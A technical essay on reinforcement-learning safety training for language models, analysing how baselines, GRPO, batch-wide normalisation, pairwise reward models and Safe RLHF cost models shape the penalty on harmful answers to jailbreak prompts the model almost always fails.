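The baseline cuts the variance of the whole gradient, which covers the changes to all three scores, by a factor of more than 30, mainly by removing the large swings between A and B. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows that the baseline that minimises this variance is an average of the rewards, with each answer weighted by its probability times the squared length of its gradient. Here that average is −0.97, very close to the baseline's value of −0.99. The baseline that would minimise the spread in P(S) alone is about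 −0.32. A baseline can therefore be nearly ideal for the whole gradient and still be a poor choice for P(S), the one probability that matters for safety.

Three visits to this prompt with groups of eight would give 24 samples. The average gain in P(S) over those samples is 0.0036η with or without the baseline. With the baseline, there is a 79% chance that no safe answer is sampled and P(S) hardly moves, and a 21% chance that P(S) rises by at least 0.0148η. Without it, P(S) nearly always moves noticeably, but about one time in five it goes down. The baseline therefore makes gains on a single prompt rarer and larger, though over thousands of similar prompts both methods come close to the average.

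Equal averages at one step also don't guarantee equal results after many steps, because each update changes which answers the model samples next. Chung and colleagues showed this with a problem in which three actions earned 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy initially chose the best action about 0.6% of the time. They trained it with the natural policy gradient, a variant that makes much larger updates when the policy samples a rare action. With the minimum-variance baseline, some of the 15 runs settled permanently on the second-best action. With a baseline half a point higher, every run converged to the best action, and so did the runs that used the average reward as the baseline. A low baseline gives most sampled actions a positive advantage, so training reinforces whatever the policy already does.

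Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, proved a related result for the same variant. If all rewards are positive and there is no baseline, the policy can get stuck on inferior actions forever. With the average reward as the baseline and a suitable step size, it reaches the best action with probability 1. Mei and colleagues attribute the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance, since the variance is unbounded in both cases.

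These results are a reason not to treat all baselines as interchangeable, but they don't show that removing the baseline would hurt safety training. When a harmful answer earns −1 and a safe one 0, training without a baseline never reinforces a sampled answer. It is equivalent to using rewards of 0 and 1 with a baseline of 1, which is high, whereas the policies that got stuck had low baselines.

### What does weaken the pressure

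Training does have little effect on prompts with harm rates near 1, and if the baseline isn't the cause, something else must be. The simplest case is a yes-or-no choice between one harmful and one safe answer, in which a single score z sets the harm rate through h = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The derivative of log π with respect to z is 1 − h for the harmful answer and −h for the safe one. With any baseline b, the expected gradient is

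h · (−1 − b) · (1 − h) + (1 − h) · (0 − b) · (−h) = −h(1 − h)

The terms with the baseline b cancel. With or without a baseline, the size of the expected gradient is 0.25 at h = 0.5 and 0.0099 at h = 0.99, about 1/25 as large.

In a yes-or-no choice at h = 0.99, a penalty of −1 without a baseline lowers z by only 0.01η, because the log-probability of a nearly certain answer hardly changes when its score does. In a hundred samples, the 99 harmful answers together lower z by 0.99η. A perfect baseline shrinks the penalties, so the 99 harmful answers lower z by only about 0.01η in total, but the one safe answer now lowers it by about 0.98η, and the total is still 0.99η.

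The factor h(1 − h) has the same value at h = 0.01 as at h = 0.99, so a prompt that the model almost always refuses loses as much expected gradient as one that almost always jailbreaks it. The lost gradient matters far more for successful jailbreaks.

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) also finds that the gradient vanishes at both extremes and links this to groups in which every answer gets the same reward. The yes-or-no calculation doesn't use groups, so the gradient would vanish even if training averaged over every possible answer.

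With many possible answers, h(1 − h) is only one factor in the expected gradient. The other is the difference between the mean gradient directions for safe and harmful answers. This difference varies from prompt to prompt, so two jailbreaks with the same harm rate can respond differently to training. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) similarly cautions that the success rate determines the strength of the reward signal, but the size of the gradient also depends on the answers.

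### The vanishing-gradient theorem

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind. For a prompt x,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · σ^(2/3)

V(x) is the expected reward, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's possible answers. L is the length of the output in tokens, and γ measures how strongly a change in the parameters can affect the model's scores for the next token. The theorem requires rewards within a fixed range, here −1 to 1, and a model that produces each token through a softmax, as language models do. The formula contains no baseline. When σ is close to zero, the expected gradient is also close to zero, however low the expected reward is.

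For rewards of 0 and −1, σ² equals h(1 − h), and the theorem is weaker than the exact calculation. Between h = 0.5 and h = 0.99, σ^(2/3) falls only about threefold, from 0.63 to 0.21, while h(1 − h) falls 25-fold. But the theorem applies much more widely. Earlier results covered models that give nearly the same answer every time, and this one also covers a model with thousands of different harmful answers, as long as they all earn about the same reward.

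Razin and colleagues extend the bound to PPO. It holds as stated at the start of each round of updates, and later in the round it has an extra term that grows as the model moves away from where it started the round. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, and a prompt that contributes almost nothing to that gradient still contributes almost nothing after rescaling.

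The experiments used GPT-2 and T5-base, which are tiny by today's standards, on seven text-generation datasets. In three of the datasets, many inputs had low rewards that hardly varied between answers, and reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these inputs least. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, the correlation between an input's initial σ and the change in its reward was 0.48 after reinforcement learning but only 0.05 after supervised finetuning, which trains the model directly on correct answers.

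Poor sampling could explain that difference, since a model that rarely produces a good answer gives noisy gradient estimates. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained a network to spread its guesses over several labels for each example, then rewarded one label per example, which in some cases was not one of those several. On those examples, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in a reasonable time, while supervised finetuning reached it quickly. A baseline has no effect on an exact gradient, so it can't have caused the failure. This is good evidence that the gradient can vanish for reasons unrelated to baselines, although the tasks did not involve safety.

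They also proved that, for a simplified linear model, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/σ², while supervised finetuning needs time at most proportional to log(1/σ). The yes-or-no choice shows the same pattern. The table gives the time each method takes to reduce the harm rate to 0.5 if it follows its expected gradient in small steps. Times are in units of 1/η, so 108 means 10,800 updates at a step size of 0.01.

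| Starting harm rate | Reinforcement learning, with or without a baseline | Supervised training on a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 108 | 6 |
| 0.999 | 1,013 | 8 |

Supervised training is faster because it supplies the refusal instead of waiting for the model to sample one. Razin and colleagues found that a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning raised the final training reward on NarrativeQA from 0.10 to 0.54. Using 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps still gave 96% of the reward reached with the full supervised phase. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus all left the training reward below 0.10.

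*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a small gradient doesn't grow quickly once training begins if the reward variance is low across the training prompts. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average variance. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but experiments with the leave-one-out baseline and GRPO, on models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with it. Because the bound uses an average over all training prompts, it doesn't rule out progress on a prompt with no variance of its own if other prompts have some.

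The same work shows that training with an accurate reward model can still be slow. Accuracy depends only on whether the model ranks answers correctly, while the speed of training also depends on how far apart it scores the answers that the language model is likely to give. In some of the experiments, a less accurate reward model with higher variance gave better results than the true reward. Even a judge that correctly labels every answer as safe or harmful has this problem on a prompt with h = 0.99, where the variance of its rewards is only 0.0099.

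## The case for fixed penalties

Instructions for making a nerve agent are just as dangerous from a model that nearly always gives them as from one that hardly ever does. The argument for a fixed penalty is that training should therefore penalize a harmful answer by the same amount, however likely the model was to give it.

Every harmful answer already earns a fixed reward of −1 on every prompt, and only the advantage shrinks. A fixed penalty therefore has to remain intact when rewards are converted into advantages, and several obvious versions don't.

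### Which penalties survive the arithmetic

If every answer in a group is harmful, raising the penalty for a harmful answer from 1 to 100 leaves every advantage at zero, because the group mean falls to −100 too. Subtracting the mean also removes any extra penalty for dangerous topics, such as −5 for every answer to a question about biological weapons, because that penalty lowers the reward for safe and harmful answers equally.

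A larger penalty does survive in a mixed group, because the safe answers don't pay it. If a harmful answer costs c and k of the G answers are safe, subtracting the group mean gives

advantage of a harmful answer = −c · k/G

advantage of a safe answer = +c · (G − k)/G

When one answer in eight is safe, a penalty of 1 produces advantages of −0.125 for each harmful answer and +0.875 for the safe one. A penalty of 100 multiplies both by 100, to −12.5 and +87.5, so it acts like a larger step size on harmful prompts. This gives safety more weight relative to everything else in the batch, such as mathematics problems. It doesn't help prompts with harm rates near 1 catch up with the others, because a prompt with a harm rate of 0.5 gets the same hundredfold increase.

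GRPO removes even this effect if the reward depends only on whether an answer is safe or harmful. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, c · √(k(G − k))/G, which is proportional to c, so c cancels. If one answer in eight is safe, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and each harmful answer gets −0.38, whether the penalty is 1 or 100. The formula that Bay and Yearick derive for GRPO's update on a mixed group therefore includes the number of answers of each kind but not the size of the reward.

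The size of the penalty matters again when the reward has a second component, such as helpfulness, but its effect isn't useful. For example, a group might contain four harmful answers, two safe and helpful ones, and two safe but useless ones. The helpful answers each get an extra reward of 1.

| Penalty | Harmful answer | Safe but useless answer | Safe and helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.90 | +0.30 | +1.51 |
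| 100 | −1.00 | +0.99 | +1.01 |

Under GRPO, making the penalty a hundred times larger increases the push against harmful answers by about a tenth and nearly eliminates the difference in advantage between a helpful answer and a useless one. A developer who tried to fix weak safety training this way would mostly get a less helpful model.

*REFLECTOR* (2026), a method for training models to catch their own mistakes during indirect jailbreaks, normalizes each reward separately before adding them together. This protects the helpfulness signal, but it also cancels out the size of a yes-or-no safety penalty, so a developer who wants to give safety more weight has to multiply the safety component after normalizing it.

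A penalty that the program adds after normalization also remains in a group where every answer is harmful. If the program adds −λ to the advantage of each harmful answer, all eight answers in such a group receive that penalty. On average, this adds λ times the gradient that the plain reward of −1 would give without a baseline. Each harmful sample therefore contributes to the update, but the expected gradient still contains the factor h(1 − h), so prompts that almost always produce harmful answers remain hard to train on.

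GRPO can't cancel the differences between penalties for different grades of harm. If the penalty is 10 for a severe violation and 1 for a mild one, a group that contains both, along with some safe answers, gives them different advantages. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested a graded reward in GRPO safety training, using the probability that a judge model assigns to its safety verdict. Two runs on a Llama model brought the success rate of HarmBench attacks down to 4% and 15%. Turning the same judge's probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts weakened the effect, which is consistent with how GRPO calculates advantages, since probabilities rarely tie. But the graded reward also made the Llama model less helpful, and all 15 saved versions lost to the original model in a comparison of general answers. Adding a helpfulness reward on harmless prompts removed most of that loss in helpfulness.

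### Dropping the baseline means choosing a zero

The most direct way to fix the penalty is to subtract no baseline from the reward. If a safe answer earns 0 and an unsafe one earns −1, this is equivalent to using a baseline of 0, the highest possible reward.

If the developer had scored safe answers 1 and harmful ones 0 and subtracted no baseline, the effective baseline would have been the reward of a harmful answer. At h = 0.99, only the one safe answer in a hundred would then produce an update, almost exactly as with a perfect per-prompt baseline. Rewards of +1 and −1 would put zero halfway between the two. The judge's verdicts are the same in all three cases, and so is the expected gradient, except that it doubles in the last. Using a fixed penalty therefore means choosing where zero lies, which the developer does by setting the reward scale, perhaps without noticing.

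### A baseline for the whole batch

A batch-wide baseline avoids this dependence on the scale. In the main version of *REINFORCE++*, Hu and colleagues subtract the mean of the whole batch and divide by its standard deviation. If a share q of the batch's answers are harmful, and leaving aside the KL penalty that the method includes in its reward, the advantages are

harmful answer: −√((1 − q)/q)

safe answer: +√(q/(1 − q))

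| Harmful share of the batch | Advantage of a harmful answer | Advantage of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9.95 | +0.10 |
| 10% | −3.00 | +0.33 |
| 50% | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 90% | −0.33 | +3.00 |
| 99% | −0.10 | +9.95 |

These values apply to every prompt in the batch. If 10% of the batch is harmful, all eight answers in an all-harmful group get −3.00, whereas GRPO would give them zero. Of the standard methods, the batch-wide baseline therefore comes closest to a fixed penalty.

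The penalty is the same for every prompt in a batch but varies between batches. If a developer fills a batch with successful jailbreaks, the batch average falls towards −1 and the penalty shrinks, which is the problem with per-prompt baselines on a larger scale. Mixing in harmless prompts, as Self-RedTeam does, prevents this. As training reduces the share of harmful responses from 10% to 1%, the penalty on each remaining one more than triples.

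The second version of the method loses this property because it subtracts the group mean first. If every response in a group is equally harmful, they all get zero, and the later normalization across the batch leaves those zeros in place. Hu and colleagues recommend this version for tasks such as tool use over many steps, where a large share of the samples are uninformative failures. Penalizing all of them can destabilize training, and subtracting the group mean filters them out. On mathematics problems where the model used Python tools, this version averaged 24.1% accuracy, against 22.6% for GRPO and 21.9% for PPO.

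A group of eight failed tool runs corresponds to an all-harmful group, so this advice is evidence against the batch-wide penalty. The two cases may differ, because a refusal is much easier to produce than a correct solution. Other results favour the batch-wide version. After training on 30 competition problems, GRPO solved 95% of those problems but none from the following year's competition. The batch-wide version solved 71% of the training problems and 2.5% of the following year's. None of these experiments involved safety training, and the methods use different standard deviations as well as different means, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the baseline.

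Hu and colleagues also advise using symmetric rewards, such as −1 and 1, with the batch-wide version. Switching from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 doubles the reward gap between good and bad answers, which halves the relative weight of the KL penalty. Their formula implies that centering the rewards on zero has no effect by itself, because adding a constant to every reward raises the batch mean by the same amount.

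### The constant that pairwise reward models leave open

A batch-wide baseline compares scores from different prompts, so a score has to mean the same thing on every prompt. Scores from a judge that labels every answer safe or harmful meet this condition, but scores from the most common kind of reward model may not, because it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt.

In each pair, a person or another model has marked the better answer. The standard method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, fits a score r so that

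P(answer A beats answer B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores appears in the formula. As Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, point out, one can add any number C(x) to all the scores for a prompt without changing a single predicted preference. The training data therefore don't determine C(x), and it can differ from prompt to prompt.

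Suppose a reward model scores a harmful answer to a jailbreak at 3 and a refusal at 5. On a recipe request, it scores a bad answer at −3 and a good one at −1. It ranks both pairs correctly. If a batch contains these four answers, the mean score is 1, so before rescaling the harmful answer gets an advantage of +2 and the good recipe gets −2. A per-prompt baseline would give −1 to both bad answers and +1 to both good ones.

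Subtracting a per-prompt baseline removes both a penalty shared by every answer to the prompt and the arbitrary constant in a pairwise reward model's scores, so a developer who uses such a model can't keep the penalty without keeping the constant. This is the best practical argument for per-prompt baselines in safety training, but it concerns only noise. A constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt averages out of the expected gradient, just as a baseline does. With a batch-wide baseline, sampling the harmful answer at +2 wrongly makes it more likely, but sampling the refusal at +4 reinforces the refusal more strongly. Over enough samples, the difference between the two rewards decides the outcome, but three visits to a prompt may not provide enough.

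Real reward models' scores are less arbitrary than the formula allows. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four human-rated answers each and had reward models pick the best 30% of all the answers. They then repeated this after subtracting each prompt's average score, which they estimated from separately generated answers. The subtraction made the selected answers less helpful for all six main reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Three of the six had been trained on pairs, and one of these had the largest drop, so its scores evidently held information about which prompts had better answers.

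On another dataset, however, average human ratings hardly differed between prompts, while differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the same six models' scores. Much of that variation doesn't correspond to anything the raters saw. The selection result also has limited relevance to policy gradients. Knowing which prompts have good answers helps when choosing training data, but the expected gradient on a prompt depends only on differences between its own answers.

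Wang and colleagues propose giving pairwise scores a usable zero by choosing a reference answer for each prompt and subtracting its score, which cancels C(x). For harmlessness, the reference is a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Any answer that the reward model scores lower than the refusal then falls below zero on every prompt, however often the model being trained gives it. They then apply log σ, which leaves differences among bad answers almost unchanged and flattens those among good ones. Scores 4 and 8 points below the reference become about −4.02 and −8.00, while scores 4 and 8 points above it become about −0.02 and almost exactly 0.

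This makes a batch-wide baseline meaningful. If the program then subtracts a group mean, the reference on its own makes no difference, because it is also the same for every answer to the prompt, and only the flattening still has an effect. Wang and colleagues trained with PPO, and their transformed rewards gave better combinations of helpfulness and harmlessness than the raw ones.

Another option is to change how the reward model learns. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory allows comparisons between answers to different prompts, and such comparisons would put the prompts' scores on a common scale. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models to match each prompt's average human rating as well as the differences within the prompt, which raised the rating of the selected answers by about 0.1 points. *WildReward* (2026)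 learns from absolute feedback in real conversations instead of pairs. Its scores separated good answers from bad ones across different prompts better than those of several pairwise models. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection test, though, it picked answers with an average rating of 3.24, within the 3.20 to 3.33 range of the six main models. A cost model with a fixed zero between safe and harmful would avoid the problem, but it needs labels marking each answer as safe or harmful.

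### How laboratories have combined safety and helpfulness

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, both trained on pairs of answers. The reward was the safety score if developers had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but only 55% of the unsafe answers scored that low.

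Meta then rescaled the scores to a common mean and spread before PPO. Meta said it did this for stability and to balance the scores properly against the KL penalty. PPO sampled only one answer per prompt, so the mean had to come from other prompts. The method therefore gave scores learned from pairwise comparisons a shared zero across prompts. Meta separately found that the scores agreed well with human quality ratings, despite the pairwise training. A critic can still subtract an estimate for each prompt, but Meta's account of the PPO stage doesn't describe the critic.

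In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI added a safety reward to the score from a helpfulness reward model instead of switching between the two. A language model checked each answer against simple statements, such as that it refuses or judges the user, and the safety reward was a weighted sum of these checks. The researchers chose the weights so that, on each prompt, a better answer's total reward was at least one point higher than a worse one's where possible.

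That procedure sets the gap between the scores of a refusal and a harmful answer, but not the scores themselves. Mu and colleagues note that prompts "may have different base rewards", and they subtracted the ideal answer's score when plotting the results. They trained with PPO, whose critic would normally learn to subtract such base rewards. In human evaluations, 97.3% of the model's answers contained no disallowed content, compared with 93.6% after training for helpfulness alone. A model that learned from human safety ratings reached 100% but refused far more harmless requests.

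More recent reports often assign each prompt to a single reward. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a pairwise reward model for helpfulness, but trained the safety reward model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. Each general query belonged to either the safety set or the helpfulness set, and only the matching model scored it. The safety scores should therefore be comparable across prompts, as a batch-wide baseline requires. But DeepSeek trained with GRPO, which subtracts the mean score for each prompt's answers and so loses this comparability. The first reinforcement learning stage used 16 answers per question, and the second kept most of these settings.

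DeepSeek also added a small reward for the proportion of words in the right language. In an all-harmful group with tied safety scores, this reward would be the only difference between answers, and GRPO would magnify it. If half of the harmful answers were entirely in the target language and the other half were 99% so, their advantages would be +1 and −1, the same as in a group that is half safe and half harmful. Scores from a learned safety model rarely tie exactly, but when they are very close, small differences in language can still outweigh the differences in safety scores.

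Meta's later work avoids baselines in a different way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sampled four answers per prompt and trained on the best one, so it had no average to subtract. If all four are harmful, however, the model is trained on a harmful answer. The paper gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and added a reward of up to 0.3 for answers likely to earn a heart emoji from users. These weights can't change which of the four answers is chosen, because each reward had its own set of prompts and a single reward model ranked all four. Increasing the weight on heart emojis made safety worse.

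OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each from 0 to 1 (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). OpenAI calls this a penalty for unsafe answers, but a severe violation earns 0, not a negative number. Training discourages such an answer only if it subtracts a positive baseline from the reward, and the paper's method section specifies neither the baseline nor the reinforcement learning algorithm.

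The product also makes the safety signal depend on the quality of the refusal. A curt refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.1 scores only 0.1 above a severe violation, while one that includes an explanation and a safe alternative might score 0.9 above it. Without division by the standard deviation, the second kind of refusal would be reinforced nine times as strongly. In a controlled comparison with refusal training, this method made answers to dual-use requests safer, with similar safety on openly malicious ones. The two methods differed in both the reward and the supervised examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed.

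*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, uses a single pairwise reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, in its final stage, with 75,815 prompts from a public collection of helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The paper describes pairwise scores as "unbounded and noisy" and warns that a higher score doesn't always mean a better answer. Of the reward models Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested, this one lost the most when they subtracted the prompt averages. Its scores carry information across prompts, but its training doesn't mark the score at which an answer becomes harmful.

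## The case for a separate measure of harm

A cost model scores harmfulness separately from helpfulness, usually with zero as the line between safe and harmful. Pairwise reward models have no such line. Eight equally harmful answers to a prompt would all score above zero, and eight equally safe ones would all score below it, but GRPO loses this difference when it subtracts the group mean. Training could use the difference to keep penalizing harmful answers on prompts where all the model's answers are harmful.

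The approach comes from Safe RLHF (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback), a method from Peking University. *BeaverTails*, a dataset paper by largely the same group, used an early version in July 2023, and *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) set out the full method that October.

### A cost model with a fixed zero

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers first label each answer safe or harmful, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The workers then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. Workers agreed with each other in 69% of helpfulness judgments and 67% of safety judgments, compared with 62% when they had to give a single overall preference.

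The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary pairwise reward model. The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels together. Write c(x, y) for the cost of answer y to prompt x. For a pair in which A is the more harmful answer, the loss is

−log σ(c(x, A) − c(x, B)) − log σ(s_A · c(x, A)) − log σ(s_B · c(x, B))

where s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual pairwise loss. The other two terms push the cost of a harmful answer above zero and that of a safe answer below it. Adding 5 to every cost on a prompt would leave the first term unchanged but make the loss on safe answers much worse. The labels therefore settle the per-prompt constant that pairwise reward models leave open. On test data, the sign of the cost matched the human label for 85% to 96% of answers, depending on the round of training.

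### How the multiplier weighs harm against helpfulness

Ideally, every answer to every prompt would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they put the limit on the average instead:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] + d ≤ 0

Here r is the helpfulness reward and d is a safety margin. The margin was 0 in the first round of training and 3 in the next two, so in those two rounds the average cost had to be −3 or lower.

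A Lagrange multiplier λ turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. The program keeps a moving average of recent costs and adjusts λ by the rule

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost + d)

where α is a step size. With the α of 0.04 from the later rounds, an average cost 5 points above the limit raises λ from 1 to 1.22 in one step, and an average 5 points below it lowers λ to 0.82.

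The language model itself trains with PPO. One critic predicts the helpfulness reward and another predicts the cost, which gives each answer a helpfulness advantage A_r and a cost advantage A_c. The update uses

(A_r − λ · A_c) / (1 + λ)

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the total weight constant. If λ rises from 1 to 9, the weight on harm rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.5 to 0.1. A rising multiplier therefore less than doubles the push against harm and works mainly by weakening the push towards helpfulness.

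Over three rounds of training, the share of answers on the evaluation set that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human judges also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca. Dai and colleagues compared one round of training that used the adaptive multiplier with runs that used seven fixed weights on the harm measure, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still gave worse results than the adaptive multiplier, as judged by GPT-4.

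These results don't show what happens on prompts with harm rates near 1. Dai and colleagues chose Alpaca-7B partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses to the same prompt, so training had plenty of safe answers to reinforce. From the second round on, they also added prompts from their own red-teaming, so the fall in harm reflects new data as well as the algorithm.

### A large multiplier times a zero advantage

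The cost model's zero line affects the multiplier λ, which depends on the average cost itself. It has much less effect on the update for a single answer, because the cost critic subtracts the expected cost for that prompt. Suppose harmful answers to a jailbreak have a cost of +5, refusals have a cost of −5, and the critic is perfect. The table shows the cost term in the combined advantage, −λ · A_c / (1 + λ), for two values of λ.

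| Harm rate h | Harmful answer, λ = 1 | Harmful answer, λ = 9 | Refusal, λ = 1 | Refusal, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.5 | −4.5 | +2.5 | +4.5 |
| 0.99 | −0.05 | −0.09 | +4.95 | +8.91 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | never sampled | never sampled |

At h = 1, every answer's cost equals the critic's prediction, so every cost advantage is zero, whatever the value of λ. The failing prompt raises the average cost and therefore the multiplier λ, but the extra weight affects only prompts whose answers differ in cost. Giving each prompt its own multiplier wouldn't solve this, because the cost advantages it multiplies would still be zero.

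The proof that baselines leave the expected gradient unchanged also applies to the cost critic. When 99% of answers are harmful (h = 0.99), the large update toward the rare refusal therefore makes up, on average, for the tiny penalties on harmful answers. Costs are also graded by severity, so harmful answers seldom have exactly the same cost, but training then reinforces the milder ones.

Separating the two measures adds a risk that a pure safety reward doesn't have. When the cost advantages vanish, the helpfulness advantages remain, and the helpfulness rankings place a detailed harmful answer above a vague one. If a prompt always gets a harmful answer, training could therefore make those answers more useful. A large λ weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. More detailed harmful answers probably also get higher cost scores, which would partly counteract the effect, but only if the cost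 model can distinguish degrees of harm.

A cost model's zero could have more effect on training if the program multiplied λ by the cost itself and left out the cost critic. In the example above, with λ = 1, every harmful answer would then get −2.5 and every refusal +2.5, whatever the harm rate. The safety labels would set the zero consistently for every prompt, but the updates would be noisier. Safe RLHF uses cost advantages instead, as does *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later version for models that also take images.

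### Safety compensation

The multiplier has its own problem, because the average cost can meet the limit even when many answers are harmful. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation". In their example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, but the second answer is harmful. This pair would fail the stricter limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds, but a pair with costs of −12 and +5 would still pass.

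Very safe answers can offset harmful ones in an average. This matters for jailbreaks because a training set can contain many prompts that the model handles very safely and a few that always produce harmful answers. If 90% of the answers score −2 for harm and the other 10% score +10, the average is −0.8. With a limit of zero, λ, the weight on harm, would fall, and training would put more weight on helpfulness while a tenth of the answers were still harmful.

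A model can meet a limit on average harm and still give many harmful answers. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) added the same kind of limit to a method that learns from ranked pairs of answers without reinforcement learning. Their preferred model had an average harm score (which they call "cost") of −0.58, just within the limit of zero, but the standard deviation was 16.70. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 49% of the answers would score above zero and so count as harmful.

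Peng and colleagues started with a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost made it no safer. Their method, which counts only violations, reduced the number of unsafe answers.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other methods that change the limit. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

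### Counting only violations

Peng and colleagues replace each cost with max(c, 0), so a very safe answer counts as zero and can't offset a harmful one. In their example, costs of −10 and +5 become 0 and 5, which changes the average from −2.5 to 2.5 and reveals the violation. They prove that penalizing this rectified cost is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe. The penalty weight λ grows with the average rectified cost, up to a cap, and never falls.

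Peng and colleagues sort the answers by their actual cost instead of rectifying the cost advantage in the same way. They point out that an advantage is only relative to the average, so an answer with a negative cost advantage can still be unsafe. The model trains on the helpfulness advantage alone for answers with a cost of zero or less, and on the Safe RLHF formula, (A_r − λ · A_c) / (1 + λ), for answers with a cost above zero.

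The absolute level of harm determines which answers get a penalty, but a cost critic still determines the size of the penalty. If every answer to a prompt is equally harmful and the critic is accurate, the program puts every answer in the unsafe set, but each penalty is λ times zero, which is zero.

Sorting also breaks the condition that makes baselines harmless on average, since the program now subtracts the critic's prediction from some answers and not from others. Take costs of 1 for harmful answers and 0 for safe ones, with a perfect critic that predicts h. A harmful answer has a cost advantage of 1 − h. A safe answer has −h, which in Safe RLHF would produce a push towards it, but the rectified method drops that term. Apart from the weight on cost, which is the same for both methods, the expected gradients of the cost part are

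Safe RLHF: ∇h

rectified method: (1 − h) · ∇h

The two updates are almost equal at h = 0.01, but at h = 0.99 the rectified method pushes against harm with a hundredth of the strength. Without the cost critic, the rectified method would give the full ∇h. So at least one way of using a baseline weakens the average update, and it does so most on the prompts where the model fails most often.

Helpfulness can make this worse. Suppose the reward model scores harmful answers to the jailbreak at 1 for helpfulness and refusals at 0. At h = 0.99, a refusal then has a helpfulness advantage of −0.99. This applies at full weight, and the refusal gets no credit for safety, so sampling a refusal makes refusals less likely. The combined advantage of a harmful answer is never below −0.01, which is far too small to offset this effect, so the average update raises the harm rate. Making the costs ten times as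 large doesn't reverse this.

This calculation assumes perfect critics and a prompt that the model nearly always fails. Peng and colleagues started from models that failed a little over half the time, according to the cost model, and their method did well. The table shows the share of answers that each judge rated unsafe.

| Starting model | Judge | Before | Safe RLHF | Rectified method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
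| Alpaca-7B | Cost model | 56% | 9% | 4% |
| Alpaca-7B | GPT-4 | 76% | 49% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Cost model | 58% | 23% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPT-4 | 78% | 54% | 31% |

The cost model used as a judge was also used in training, so the GPT-4 rows are better evidence. On both models, the average helpfulness reward rose slightly with the rectified method and fell with Safe RLHF. These results support the claim that limits on average harm leave harmful answers in place. They don't show which prompts improved, because the tests took only one answer per prompt. The rectified method may have helped mainly on prompts that the model already answered safely some of the time.

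### Absolute labels and a fixed penalty weight

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) changed both the cost model and the multiplier. Its cost model learns only from safe and harmful labels, not rankings, and outputs a probability of harm. It was trained on 2,500 labelled answers, including harmful answers to jailbreaks and safe answers that contain alarming words.

In place of the adaptive multiplier, they use a fixed weight λ and the objective

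maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ · max(E[c(x, y)] − limit, 0)

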